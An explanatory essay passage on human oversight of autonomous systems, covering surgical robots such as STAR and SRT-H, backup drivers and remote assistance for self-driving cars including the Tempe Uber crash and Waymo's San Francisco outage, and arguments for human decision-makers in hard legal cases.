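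Bone suits this method because it is rigid, so a scan taken before the operation is still accurate during it. Laser eye surgery is similar. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and the lasers then cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Soft tissue moves and changes shape during the operation, so a plan from the day before would soon be out of date.

### STAR

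The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) makes its plan during the operation. Saeidi and colleagues used it to stitch two ends of bowel together (an anastomosis). STAR waits for a pause in the animal's breathing, scans the bowel, and works out where the stitches should go. The operator chooses between evenly spaced stitches and a plan with extra ones at the corners, where leaks are hard to prevent. After each stitch, STAR scans the bowel again. If the tissue has moved more than 3 mm, it alerts the operator to make and approve a new plan. If a stitch misses, the operator adjusts the tool's position and has the robot repeat the stitch.

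The researchers tested STAR on artificial bowel and then on four live pigs. In the pig tests, they added human checks, including approval before the needle fired. A surgeon operated on a fifth pig by hand for comparison.

| Test | Stitches | Right first time | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, five artificial bowels | 118 | 83% | 55 |
| STAR, four live pigs | 86 | 66% | 62 |
| Surgeon by hand, one live pig | 21 | 57% | 26 |

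A person had to correct STAR's position for 29 of the 86 stitches in live pigs. The surgeon repositioned her needle more often per stitch, but she noticed and corrected the problem herself. On artificial bowel, STAR spaced its stitches more regularly than surgeons did by hand or with a da Vinci robot.

A week later the researchers measured how much pressure each join could hold, up to 1.2 pounds per square inch. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's reached that limit. STAR's other two failed at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins, but two weak joins out of four are poor support for that, and one comparison animal is too few to show how often a surgeon's joins would be weak. The results better support the conclusion that a robot can do most of this stitching in a living animal with a person correcting it.

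### SRT-H

Unlike STAR, which follows planning methods that engineers designed for one task, SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer) learned by imitating people. It performs the middle part of a gallbladder removal, closing the bile duct and an artery with three clips each and cutting between the clips. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, none of which were used in its training, and it succeeded on all eight without human intervention.

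The system uses two models to run a da Vinci robot. The first uses recent camera images to choose the next step in words, such as "grab gallbladder". The second turns the words into movements. If something goes wrong, the first model can issue a correction instead, such as moving one arm to the right. In one video on the project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), the robot is about to clip both tubes together, and a correction makes it clip only one. During training, the researchers deliberately put the robot in bad positions and showed it how to recover. *ImitateCholec* describes the training data, which includes more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 gallbladders.

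Correcting errors matters because small risks add up over an operation. This operation had 17 steps. If each had a 99 per cent chance of success and no error could be corrected, the robot would complete the sequence only about 84 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁷).

Eight successes out of eight are encouraging but leave the failure rate uncertain. A robot that failed one operation in ten would still complete eight in a row about 43 per cent of the time. People loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse would for a surgeon. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the study, SRT-H was nearly 41 per cent slower than an expert surgeon. The test did not include breathing or real bleeding, although the robot coped when the researchers added red dye to look like blood.

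### Live rabbits in 2026

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues reported that a learned system had removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. They trained it on 849 recordings of a surgeon operating on four other rabbits using ordinary hand-held instruments with attached sensors. Two robot arms then grasped and lifted the appendix and cut it with an electric current.

The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, used keypresses to tell the robot which phase the operation was in, and could take control back at any moment. In the three successful cases, the robot was in control for 34, 17 and 15 seconds. In the fourth, a safety program stopped one arm at the handover because of its joint position, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

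The robot was supposed to recognise the phase from the camera image, but its estimate matched the surgeon's only about a quarter of the time. In earlier tests on a dead rabbit, it had typically jumped ahead to the final phase, the cut, within about eleven seconds. The robot could make the movements but could not reliably time them, so the surgeon decided when they should happen.

The researchers also found that imitating the surgeon more closely did not make the robot safer. As they let more of the system's image-reading part adapt to the recordings, the system predicted the surgeon's movements slightly better. But the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strayed dangerously from its entry point rose from 6 to 69 per cent. They could discover this only by running each version of the system in the simulator.

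Autonomous robotic surgery on soft tissue is still mostly a research subject, as *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) confirms. Axel Krieger, who worked on both STAR and SRT-H, told Science Friday in *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that his team would test on live pigs next, before designing a first study in people. He expected smaller functions, such as suction or holding tissue, to reach hospitals sooner.

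### What makes an operation hard for a robot

*Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* compares anatomy to the road in self-driving and attributes most of the difficulty of automating surgery to it. Anatomy varies between patients, different organs can have similar textures, and tissue shifts with breathing and gut movements. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* adds that a small error in the chest can be very serious because the great vessels are close by. STAR performed worse in live pigs, partly because swollen tissue did not fit in the tool's jaw and the animals' sizes affected which places the tool could reach.

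Robots can detect some of these problems by measurement. STAR measures how far the bowel has moved, and the rabbit robot would have stopped if an instrument had strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point. These alarms resemble the "undecided" result of a legal program. They work when the problem changes a quantity that somebody thought to measure.

If a robot mistakes an unusual artery for the bile duct, it may not trigger any alarm, because it can place three clips perfectly on the wrong tube while keeping every movement within its limits. A surgeon might notice the mistake because she knows what should lie behind the gallbladder, or because she stops when she cannot confidently identify a structure. To do so, she has to follow the anatomy closely, even if the robot has made no mistakes all morning.

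### How fast the surgeon must take over

If a tool is a distance *d* from something it must not touch and is moving toward it at speed *v*, the surgeon has *d*/*v* seconds to intervene. The rabbit robot's controller had a speed limit of 50 mm a second. At that speed, a tool 10 mm from an artery would reach it in a fifth of a second, before most people could react. At 5 mm a second, the surgeon would have two seconds.

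Yee and colleagues do not report how long the surgeon would have needed to regain control. The robot applied the current for only three to five seconds in each rabbit, so it might have finished before a surgeon who hesitated could intervene. Other safeguards kept the robot from switching on the current unless the cutting jaw was closed and an operator's safety lock allowed it.

Engineers can give people more time by slowing the robot down, as Krieger says his team did with SRT-H. They can also make the robot wait for permission before an irreversible step, as STAR did before firing the needle in live pigs. Both add time under anaesthetic. Planning and supervision took about 19 of STAR's 62 minutes.

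Stopping the robot may not be enough. When a milling tool stops, the bone stays as it was, but a cut artery keeps bleeding, and the surgeon has to reach it with an instrument and close it. She therefore needs to be ready to operate, with suitable tools at hand.

### Responsibility for harm

The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, in its view, a surgeon directly and continuously controls every device it has cleared. Lee and colleagues explain that, on this view, the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure. This makes sense for da Vinci, at least when the machine works properly, because the surgeon makes every cut.

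It fits a bone-milling robot less well. If the surgeon approved a bad plan, she had a chance to reject it. If the robot departed from a good plan, the manufacturer seems more naturally to blame, unless the surgeon had time to notice and stop the robot. A surgeon with a fifth of a second to react would be there mainly to take the blame, like some officials who have to approve hundreds of decisions a day.

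The surgeon's responsibility also affects how much evidence a manufacturer must produce. Most of the 49 robots reached the market by a route that requires proof of substantial equivalence to an existing device, and only 19 had clinical data, though these included all three at level 3. Regulators can accept this partly because a surgeon decides what the robot may do. Lee and colleagues doubt this will be enough for more autonomous robots. They also mention a concern that such robots might count as practising medicine, which in the United States is more a matter for medical societies than for the FDA.

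### Loss of manual skill

Krieger wants surgeons to be able to watch the robot do parts of an operation and step in if necessary. He argues that this would help them with a growing caseload and with operations late in the day, when they are tired. But a surgeon who mostly watches gets less practice, and the cases she has to take over will tend to be the difficult ones.

Suppose a surgeon removes 200 gallbladders a year by hand. If a robot took over 95 per cent of them, she would be left with ten, nearly all of them unusual or already going wrong. An experienced surgeon might manage for some years on what she had learned before, but her trainees would never have done the 190 ordinary operations from which surgeons learn what normal anatomy looks like.

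This is a forecast. Surgeons who use da Vinci still make every movement, so they keep practising, though at a console. Hospitals could also reserve some routine operations for surgeons to do by hand, or have them practise on simulators. Either would use up some of the time the robot saved. The skill would still matter, because the operation on the fourth rabbit needed somebody who could finish it.

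### Conditions that help the surgeon

Supervision is easier in surgery than in a benefit office. A surgeon can approve a plan before the robot does anything irreversible. She sees the plan as a shape on a scan or a row of proposed stitches, which she can compare with the patient in front of her. An official who approves a refusal usually sees only a conclusion and some reasons.

Surgeons can also check much of the result physically. They can measure a milled cavity against the plan, and Saeidi and colleagues could measure how well each join held. Some failures appear only later, such as a tumour that grows back because the surgeon left some of it behind. Even then, surgeons mostly agree on what went wrong, whereas two tribunals may never agree about Mr P and Ms P.

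When a surgeon supervises a robot, a specialist is already in the room, so nobody has to decide whether to refer the case to her, and she knows the patient's history when trouble starts. But the robot saves little of her time if she has to watch the whole operation. The robot STAR took more than twice as long as the surgeon in the comparison operation.

Except in emergencies, the patient has also agreed to the operation. She can ask how much the robot will do by itself, and can refuse or look for another surgeon. Her consent means less if she doesn't understand the answer, which is a risk when "robotic surgery" covers both a machine that copies a surgeon's hand movements and one that mills bone to a plan. Under anaesthetic she can't object, so she depends on the person watching to object for her.

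## How people back up self-driving cars

Someone who backs up a self-driving car may go for weeks without having to do anything, whereas a surgeon who supervises a robot concentrates on one operation at a time. Companies have used people as backups in three ways: a driver watches the road constantly, a driver takes over when the car alerts her, or a person in an office answers questions the car sends.

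### Who has to act

Engineers classify self-driving systems by the SAE levels, a scale from the standards body SAE International. *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) describes the levels by what they require of the driver.

| Level | What the system does | Who must act when it cannot cope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The driver, who does all the driving |
| 1 | Helps with one task, such as holding a speed | The driver, who stays in charge |
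| 2 | Steers, accelerates and brakes | The driver, who must watch the road constantly |
| 3 | Drives and watches the road | The driver, when the system calls her |
| 4 | Drives in certain places and conditions | The system, by bringing the car to a stop |
| 5 | Drives anywhere | The system |

At level 2 the driver has to notice trouble herself, while at level 3 the system has to notice it and alert her in time to take over. A level 4 car has no backup driver, so its makers have to specify what it should do in every situation. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mind the Gaps* that this includes situations where the car can't reach a completely safe state.

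### A driver who watches the road

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed her bicycle across a four-lane road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

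| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Ms Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
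| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The system never classified Ms Herzberg as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk. Each time the system changed its classification, it also discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber already knew that people cross this way, because its operators had met such pedestrians before and their training covered them.

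The car did not brake hard even after it detected the emergency. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had made the system wait one second, during which the operator was supposed to take over. The system did not alert her when that second began. Once the second was over, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely. By then it could not, so the system sounded an alert when the car was about 12 feet away.

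Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the death, but Uber had switched it off because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Ms Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly.

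That left the operator as the main safeguard. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. On the night of the crash, she streamed a video for the whole trip and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

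The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it rarely fails. Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times. Automation complacency is closely related to automation bias. Studies have found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving a car can make the person watching it less reliable.

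About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. After the crash, it installed a system that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends the video to a supervisor. It also limited operators to four hours at the wheel per shift and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The braking is probably the most useful change, because it still works when the operator isn't paying attention.

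### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, along with Ms Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) begins with this crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having limited control over it.

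Her main examples are older, including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators then shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters whose blockage started the accident. Two weeks later, a newspaper headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error".

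The Uber operator is a less clear example. The staff at Three Mile Island were trying to interpret false readings, while she was watching a video and would probably have had time to act if she had been watching the road. She deserves some of the blame. But Uber had chosen the one-second delay, the late alert and the single operator, and it could have discovered the phone use by reviewing its footage. If investigators had stopped at the video, Uber could have replaced her with a more careful operator and changed nothing else, even though almost anyone becomes less attentive after watching for a long time.

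### A driver called back on request

At level 3, the driver may look away from the road, so nobody can blame her for failing to notice a hazard. The system has to detect when she must take over and give her enough time to respond.

Uber's car also sounded an alert for the operator to take control when it was about to leave the area that Uber had mapped. If the operator didn't take control, the car sounded a second alert and gradually slowed down. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

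The three-second figure is a single measurement, from somebody whose job was to be ready. It shows how quickly she took the controls, not how long she would have needed to understand a complicated scene. A driver absorbed in a film might well take longer. At 44 mph a car travels about 194 feet in three seconds, before the driver begins to brake, and Uber's car detected the emergency in Tempe when it was less than 80 feet away. Even Volvo's collision warning would have sounded only 2.5 seconds before impact, according to the simulation. The operator might have reacted faster to a collision warning, but a driver who had to look up from a film could easily have been too late.

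Takeover requests therefore suit problems that the system can predict, such as the end of a mapped road. They do little when the system misclassifies a hazard, because it then doesn't detect that it needs help. Some companies have avoided relying on takeover requests for similar reasons. Google dropped one automated driving feature after a test user fell asleep at the wheel, according to a 2017 news report that Chesterman cites, and several carmakers have said they would skip level 3.

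### Remote assistance

In remote assistance, a person gives a vehicle advice or authorisation from a distance while it keeps driving itself. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. At a hearing the next day, Waymo's safety chief revealed that some of the company's assistants work in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

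Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its human assistants don't watch the cars continuously but respond to requests that a car sends when it meets an ambiguous situation. An assistant might confirm what is happening or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's system checks the suggestion and can use or reject it. In an example from Waymo's letter to Markey, an assistant suggested a route, and the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross it.

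The car keeps control while it waits for a reply, which usually takes seconds. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve most of their requests before an assistant answers. The cars send some requests as an extra check, even when they could confidently continue.

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. About half the assistants worked in the Philippines, while a team in the United States handled collisions and other complex events. Waymo would not disclose how often its cars request help, so outsiders cannot tell how busy the assistants are. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, did not give a figure either. Senator Markey's office (2026) criticised the companies' lack of transparency and reported wide differences in assistants' qualifications and response times.

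Tesla's staff can go beyond giving advice and take direct control of a car as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in February that nobody had yet used it outside training.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman thinks companies make too much of the difference between advising a car and driving it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that the real question is whether the car and the assistant together are safe enough. The difference does matter for delays. Waymo's signals typically take a quarter of a second to travel between a car and an assistant abroad, which would seriously handicap someone steering but hardly matters to someone answering a question. But Koopman is right that advice can still cause harm. A car can see a cyclist in its way,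 but it may not be able to tell that an assistant has misread a police officer's hand signal.

### Crossing a solid line

Sometimes a self-driving car detects everything around it correctly, but the law makes it hard to proceed. Suppose a removal van blocks a narrow street, and the only way past is over a solid line that drivers may not cross. Most human drivers would wait for a gap and go round. A car that follows the rule could be stuck until the van leaves, unless the traffic code has an exception for obstructions. Even then, somebody has to decide whether a van that may leave in two minutes counts as an obstruction.

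The procedure in May Mobility's letter to Markey would suit this case, though the letter doesn't mention solid lines. The company's vehicle proposes a manoeuvre outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, and an assistant approves it or suggests something else. The vehicle then checks the road and can delay or refuse. With the van, the assistant would decide whether crossing the line was acceptable, leaving the vehicle to determine when it was safe.

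Neither of them has any authority to say what the traffic code means. A police officer could still stop the car, and a court could disagree with the assistant. The engineers had also decided earlier which manoeuvres need approval. If they had pre-approved crossing solid lines, no person would consider the van. A transport authority could publish an answer for every company to follow, which would be better than leaving each engineer to choose one, as the programmers who encoded a speed limit had to do.

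An assistant who isn't sure can also leave the car where it is. The passengers lose some time, but the van will eventually move.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

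Waymo's cars apply the legal rule for a junction with dark traffic lights, treating it as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and they take turns. But a car would sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm that this was right. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and that so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service, had the cars pull over and returned them to its depots in stages.

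A company can seem to have plenty of staff and still run out. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 cars and ten assistants. Each request for help takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can answer 1,200 an hour. On a normal day each car asks for help once every two hours, which makes an average of 500 requests an hour. If the requests are independent of one another, the hourly total varies little, with a standard deviation of about √500 ≈ 22, and the company's capacity looks generous.

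In a power cut, each moving car asks once every 20 minutes, and the 1,000 cars send 50 requests a minute. The assistants still answer 20. If cars stand still while they wait, then after *t* minutes the number waiting is about

600 × (1 − e^(−*t*/20)).

After ten minutes, about 236 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait nearly 12 minutes. The queue stops growing at 600 cars only because the other 400 send just 20 requests a minute. To keep the queue from growing at all, the company would need 25 assistants, although about four could handle the work on a normal day.

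The calculation leaves out that some of the stopped cars were blocking others, as Smith, a law professor, noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. An assistant who answers the first car in the queue for help may achieve nothing if the car blocking it is still waiting. Smith suggests that companies need to manage the cars as a connected system instead of treating each one separately.

A company could hire enough people for the worst day, but most of them would have nothing to do on other days. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests for help, and is giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can pass more decisively through junctions where the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check that Waymo had added out of caution. Waymo says the check suited its early, smaller operations. It has not published how often assistants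 changed a car's planned action at these junctions, which would show how much safety the check provided.

Smith also suggests that a car may belong at level 3 instead of level 4 if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. It has stopped because it needs a person, and it hasn't reached a place where it can safely wait for one. On this view, a company's cars could pass every test of their driving, and its system would still not be level 4 if too few people were available to respond when the cars needed help.

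### Time, stopping and results

Remote assistance works as well as it does because companies leave urgent decisions to the car. An operator in Tempe would have had two to four seconds to react at best, and a remote assistant could need most of that time just to look at the picture. Waymo says in its letter that its cars handle braking and evasive action themselves, and that requests for assistance are not meant for avoiding collisions.

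The less urgent questions can wait because a car can usually stop. Aurora says that if nobody answers a request, its truck will do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. A surgeon can't safely stop while an artery is bleeding. But a car needs a suitable place to stop, and at hundreds of San Francisco junctions, stopping made things worse for everyone behind. Senator Markey's office argues that companies need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance when no driver is in the vehicle to step in.

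Driving also produces results that people can count. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Comparing against drivers in the same areas is more informative than using a national average, because city streets and country highways have different risks.

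However, Waymo made the comparison itself, and its fleet has grown since. At the rate it reported in February, more than four million miles a week, the cars would have driven at least another 127 million miles by early October 2026. Serious crashes are rare, so the percentage probably rests on a small number of them. It also measures the combined performance of the cars and their human assistants. Nobody outside Waymo can work out how much of the improvement came from the assistants without knowing how often the cars requested help and how often the answer changed what they did. The figure also leaves out harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as the delay to an ambulance behind a stopped taxi.

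## The argument for a human in hard legal cases

The usual argument for sending hard legal questions to a person has four premises:

1. Existing rules leave some legal questions open.
2. A person should settle those questions.
3. Courts and agencies can identify them in time.
4. The person who receives them will really decide them.

Whether a ban on vehicles in the park covers roller skates, and whether a mother can recover for shock she suffered at the hospital, are good evidence that the law leaves some questions open, though a follower of Dworkin would say that even these have right answers. Courts and agencies can identify such questions only some of the time, because filters catch gaps and conflicts in the rules better than they catch mistakes made with high confidence. Whether the official assigned to a case really decides it depends on her working conditions, and she may not if she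 is given a finished letter and five minutes to read it.

People who make the argument often assume that a person should settle the open questions. On that assumption, an official, not a language model, should decide whether Ms Hale and Mr Dunn live together as a couple. There are several reasons for thinking so, and they don't all apply to the same cases.

### Accuracy

The simplest reason to keep a human in hard cases is that a person may notice what the rules left out, such as an ambulance that needs to enter a park where vehicles are banned. That is a good reason to have people check a program's answers, but it gives little support for having them decide questions on which careful people disagree.

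On those questions, people can be very inconsistent. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas describes a study of American asylum applications that were randomly assigned to judges. One judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. If both had decided the same applications at those rates, they would have disagreed about at least 83 per cent of them (88 − 5). If every application has a right answer, one of the two judges is wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 83 per cent, and at least one judge is wrong in more than 41 per cent of cases.

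These two judges are the extremes, and chance may explain part of the gap if either heard only a few cases. The law may also leave the outcome of many applications open. If so, neither judge is necessarily wrong, but whether a refugee can stay depends on which judge she happens to get.

With a single model, the outcome would no longer depend on which judge heard the case, but nobody can tell whether the model would answer the open questions more accurately than judges do, because there is nothing to check either set of answers against. Accuracy is therefore a weak reason to prefer a person in hard cases, unless that person can find out something the model can't. For example, an official who visits the flat may learn things about Ms Hale and Mr Dunn that aren't in the file.

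### Uncertainty about what the law is for

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, makes a more careful argument about getting decisions right, starting from normative or moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do. A judge may know all the facts of a case and still be unsure whether she ought to follow a statute's words or its purpose. The designers of an AI judge face the same problem. They usually pick the most plausible theory of judging and build it in, but Cox argues that this is irrational.

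Suppose the designers think that theory A has a 51 per cent chance of being correct and theory B a 49 per cent chance. In a particular case, theory A allows a ruling for either side, while theory B allows only a ruling for the plaintiff. Someone unsure which theory is correct should rule for the plaintiff, since both theories allow that ruling. A machine that follows only theory A might rule for the defendant.

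Picking one theory also ignores the stakes. Suppose theory A has a 90 per cent chance of being correct and favours the defendant, but treats a ruling for the plaintiff as a minor mistake. Theory B, with a 10 per cent chance, treats a ruling for the defendant as a huge mistake. If a minor mistake costs 1 and a huge one costs 100, the expected costs are

plaintiff wins: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

defendant wins: 0.1 × 100 = 10.

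The machine that follows theory A rules for the defendant anyway.

In Ms Hale's case, an official might think that the couple test is probably about sharing money, which would make Ms Hale and Mr Dunn a couple. She might also give some weight to the view that the test is about commitment, which would make them only friends. If Ms Hale would lose her home after a wrongful refusal, while a wrongful award would cost the council a modest sum, the less likely view may deserve more weight than its probability suggests.

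However, a judge who always follows her favourite theory makes the same mistake as the machine, because she also ignores her uncertainty. Engineers can also try to build machines that take several theories into account, and Cox notes that some researchers are working on machines designed to treat their objectives as uncertain. The hardest part is comparing how serious a mistake is under each theory, since two theories may not measure mistakes on the same scale, or on any scale, and judges have no agreed method for this either.

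Cox's imaginary AI judge follows explicit rules, which keeps the example simple. A language model has no single, deliberately chosen theory of judging, so the argument applies to it less directly. The argument gives a strong reason not to settle every future case by one choice made in advance, but a weaker reason to have a person decide. Cox reaches a similar view, and thinks the main question is whether to resolve the uncertainty for many cases at once or one case at a time.

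### A hearing and honest reasons

Tasioulas gives a reason for keeping a human that does not depend on people reaching better results. He begins with two kinds of doctor in Plato's *Laws*. One treats slaves, hurrying from patient to patient and prescribing by trial and error without explaining anything. The other treats free citizens, asks about the illness, explains the treatment and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Even if both cured the same number of people, most patients would prefer the second.

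Tasioulas argues that law should treat people as free citizens. Under the rule of law, they can learn the rules beforehand and plan around them, which respects their ability to reason about what to do. A judge extends the same respect to them at trial by listening to their arguments and showing that the law decided the case. A machine might reach the same result without doing either.

He doubts that a machine's written reasons would solve the problem, since they may not have influenced the result. In one experiment, an image classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies was actually detecting snow. Another system, Lex Machina, predicts the outcome of American patent cases from information such as the names of the judges and law firms. A court that decided cases this way might often reach the same results as human judges, but a company that lost because of its choice of law firm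 would have good reason to complain.

Some courts already require reasons that people can follow. *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) cites a 2019 ruling by Italy's highest administrative court on algorithms in public administration. The court accepted that automating standard procedures could be useful, but required the authority to translate the algorithm's technical formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges can understand.

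Cox replies that honest human judges do not always give their real reasons either. In a hypothetical case, a defendant has harmed the plaintiff in order to save other people. Under one theory he must pay, because nobody may use another person merely as a means, while under another he owes nothing, because public necessity is a complete defence. Under each theory, the other's answer is an obvious and serious mistake. A judge who thinks the two theories equally likely to be correct could rationally flip a coin. But he couldn't say so in his opinion, because a coin flip is no reason to decide this case under either theory, so he would publish the reasons for whichever side won the flip.

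Few real cases are so evenly balanced, but Cox argues that more realistic ways of handling uncertainty have the same effect. This seriously weakens the claim that people should decide because only they can explain their decisions truthfully. It does less to weaken the claim that people should listen to both sides, because the judge with the coin has still done so, and either side might have said something that decided the case.

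A stronger objection is that hearings take time. Tasioulas cites backlogs of about 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. The right to a human judge is worth little to someone who waits ten years to see one. If Ms Hale falls behind with her rent while she waits for an official, a quick answer from a machine might serve her better, provided she can still ask for a person afterwards.

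The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors, though she herself would prefer the algorithm. Tasioulas thinks the offenders have noticed something valuable, but he leaves open how much it should count against better results. An authority could let people choose between a quick machine decision and a slower human one, but a tenant who is about to lose her home would have little choice but to take the quick one.

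Tasioulas's argument also isn't limited to hard cases. A claimant who loses under a clear rule may want a hearing just as much. If people are owed a hearing, she presumably is too.

### Making rules for later cases

A decision in a hard case can become the rule for later ones. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, told the interviewer Andy Fitch that most commercial disputes that reach judgment could go either way. He therefore thinks the quality of a decision often depends less on the two companies than on how well its reasoning will work as a precedent.

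Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that machines would do this part of judging badly. A system that has learned from past decisions can apply their pattern to new cases, but it cannot revise that pattern to reflect changes in society's moral views, so case law would stagnate. For example, a system trained on the hospital cases decided before the mother's claim might keep refusing such claims long after most people thought they should succeed.

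One objection is that legislatures can change the law too, and voters can remove legislators they dislike. The couple test supports this, since Parliament opened marriage to same-sex couples. A court or agency that found a gap in the rules could report it to the legislature instead of filling it.

But legislatures are slow, and few politicians will spend a week on whether a mother has to be at the roadside to claim for shock. A new statute would also normally come too late for her, and its own general words would raise new questions.

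Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, has a different answer to the worry about stagnation. He would replace AI judges about every three years and have a panel of human evaluators choose the new version. The evaluators might serve staggered terms of 18 years, so that the court didn't swing with every change in public mood. People would still control the direction of the law, but by choosing a judge instead of deciding cases. But the evaluators would base their choice on test cases, and a case that changes the law may well be one that nobody thought to test.

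The need to develop the law is a good reason to have people in appeal courts. It is a weaker reason to have them in a benefit office, because one official's decision that Mr Dunn is a friend does not bind other officials. If every council used the same program, its decisions would in effect bind them all.

### Responsibility

People can want a human to decide so that someone answers for the decision, and this reason applies especially to hard cases. If no rule settles Ms Hale's claim, somebody has to choose the outcome, and she can reasonably ask who chose it and why. The council can't just point to a rule that Parliament is responsible for, as it could if a clear rule settled her claim.

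Tasioulas uses "answerability" to describe how a human judge commits herself to following the law and to a particular decision as what the law requires. A losing party can value this commitment even if she thinks the decision is wrong. He argues that a machine cannot make such a commitment because it cannot step back and consider whether it ought to follow the law at all. Volokh instead regards a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair and sound results, so if a machine's opinions persuade us that its results are fairer and sounder, we have what we wanted.

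Defenders of AI judges can also say that people remain responsible for the machine, because people chose its training data, tested it, and decided to use it. Tasioulas accepts this but thinks it is a different kind of responsibility. The minister who buys a system answers to the public for its overall record, but she did not decide Ms Hale's case and can't defend that decision. Similarly, a minister could answer for Robodebt without knowing anything about Ms Tran's payslips.

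An authority could satisfy the demand for a responsible person merely by finding someone to sign the decisions. That person would then become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. This is arguably worse than having no official at all, since it draws attention away from the people who designed the system.

Responsibility therefore justifies having a human decide only if that person could have decided otherwise and can give her own reasons. An authority that can't afford such a person for every hard case could still promise to compensate people for the machine's mistakes, regardless of fault. Compensation would pay Ms Hale's rent, but it would be of little use if the dispute were about where her child should live.

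### What carries over from surgery and driving

Wu warns against modeling legal automation on the way surgeons and safety drivers work with machines. If software diagnoses illness more accurately than a doctor, he told Fitch, a patient has little reason to prefer the doctor just because she is human. The same goes for cars that have fewer accidents than human drivers. But in law, people also care about who made the decision and how. Wu doubts that many would accept a program's verdict in a serious criminal trial, even if the program followed the law better than the average jury.

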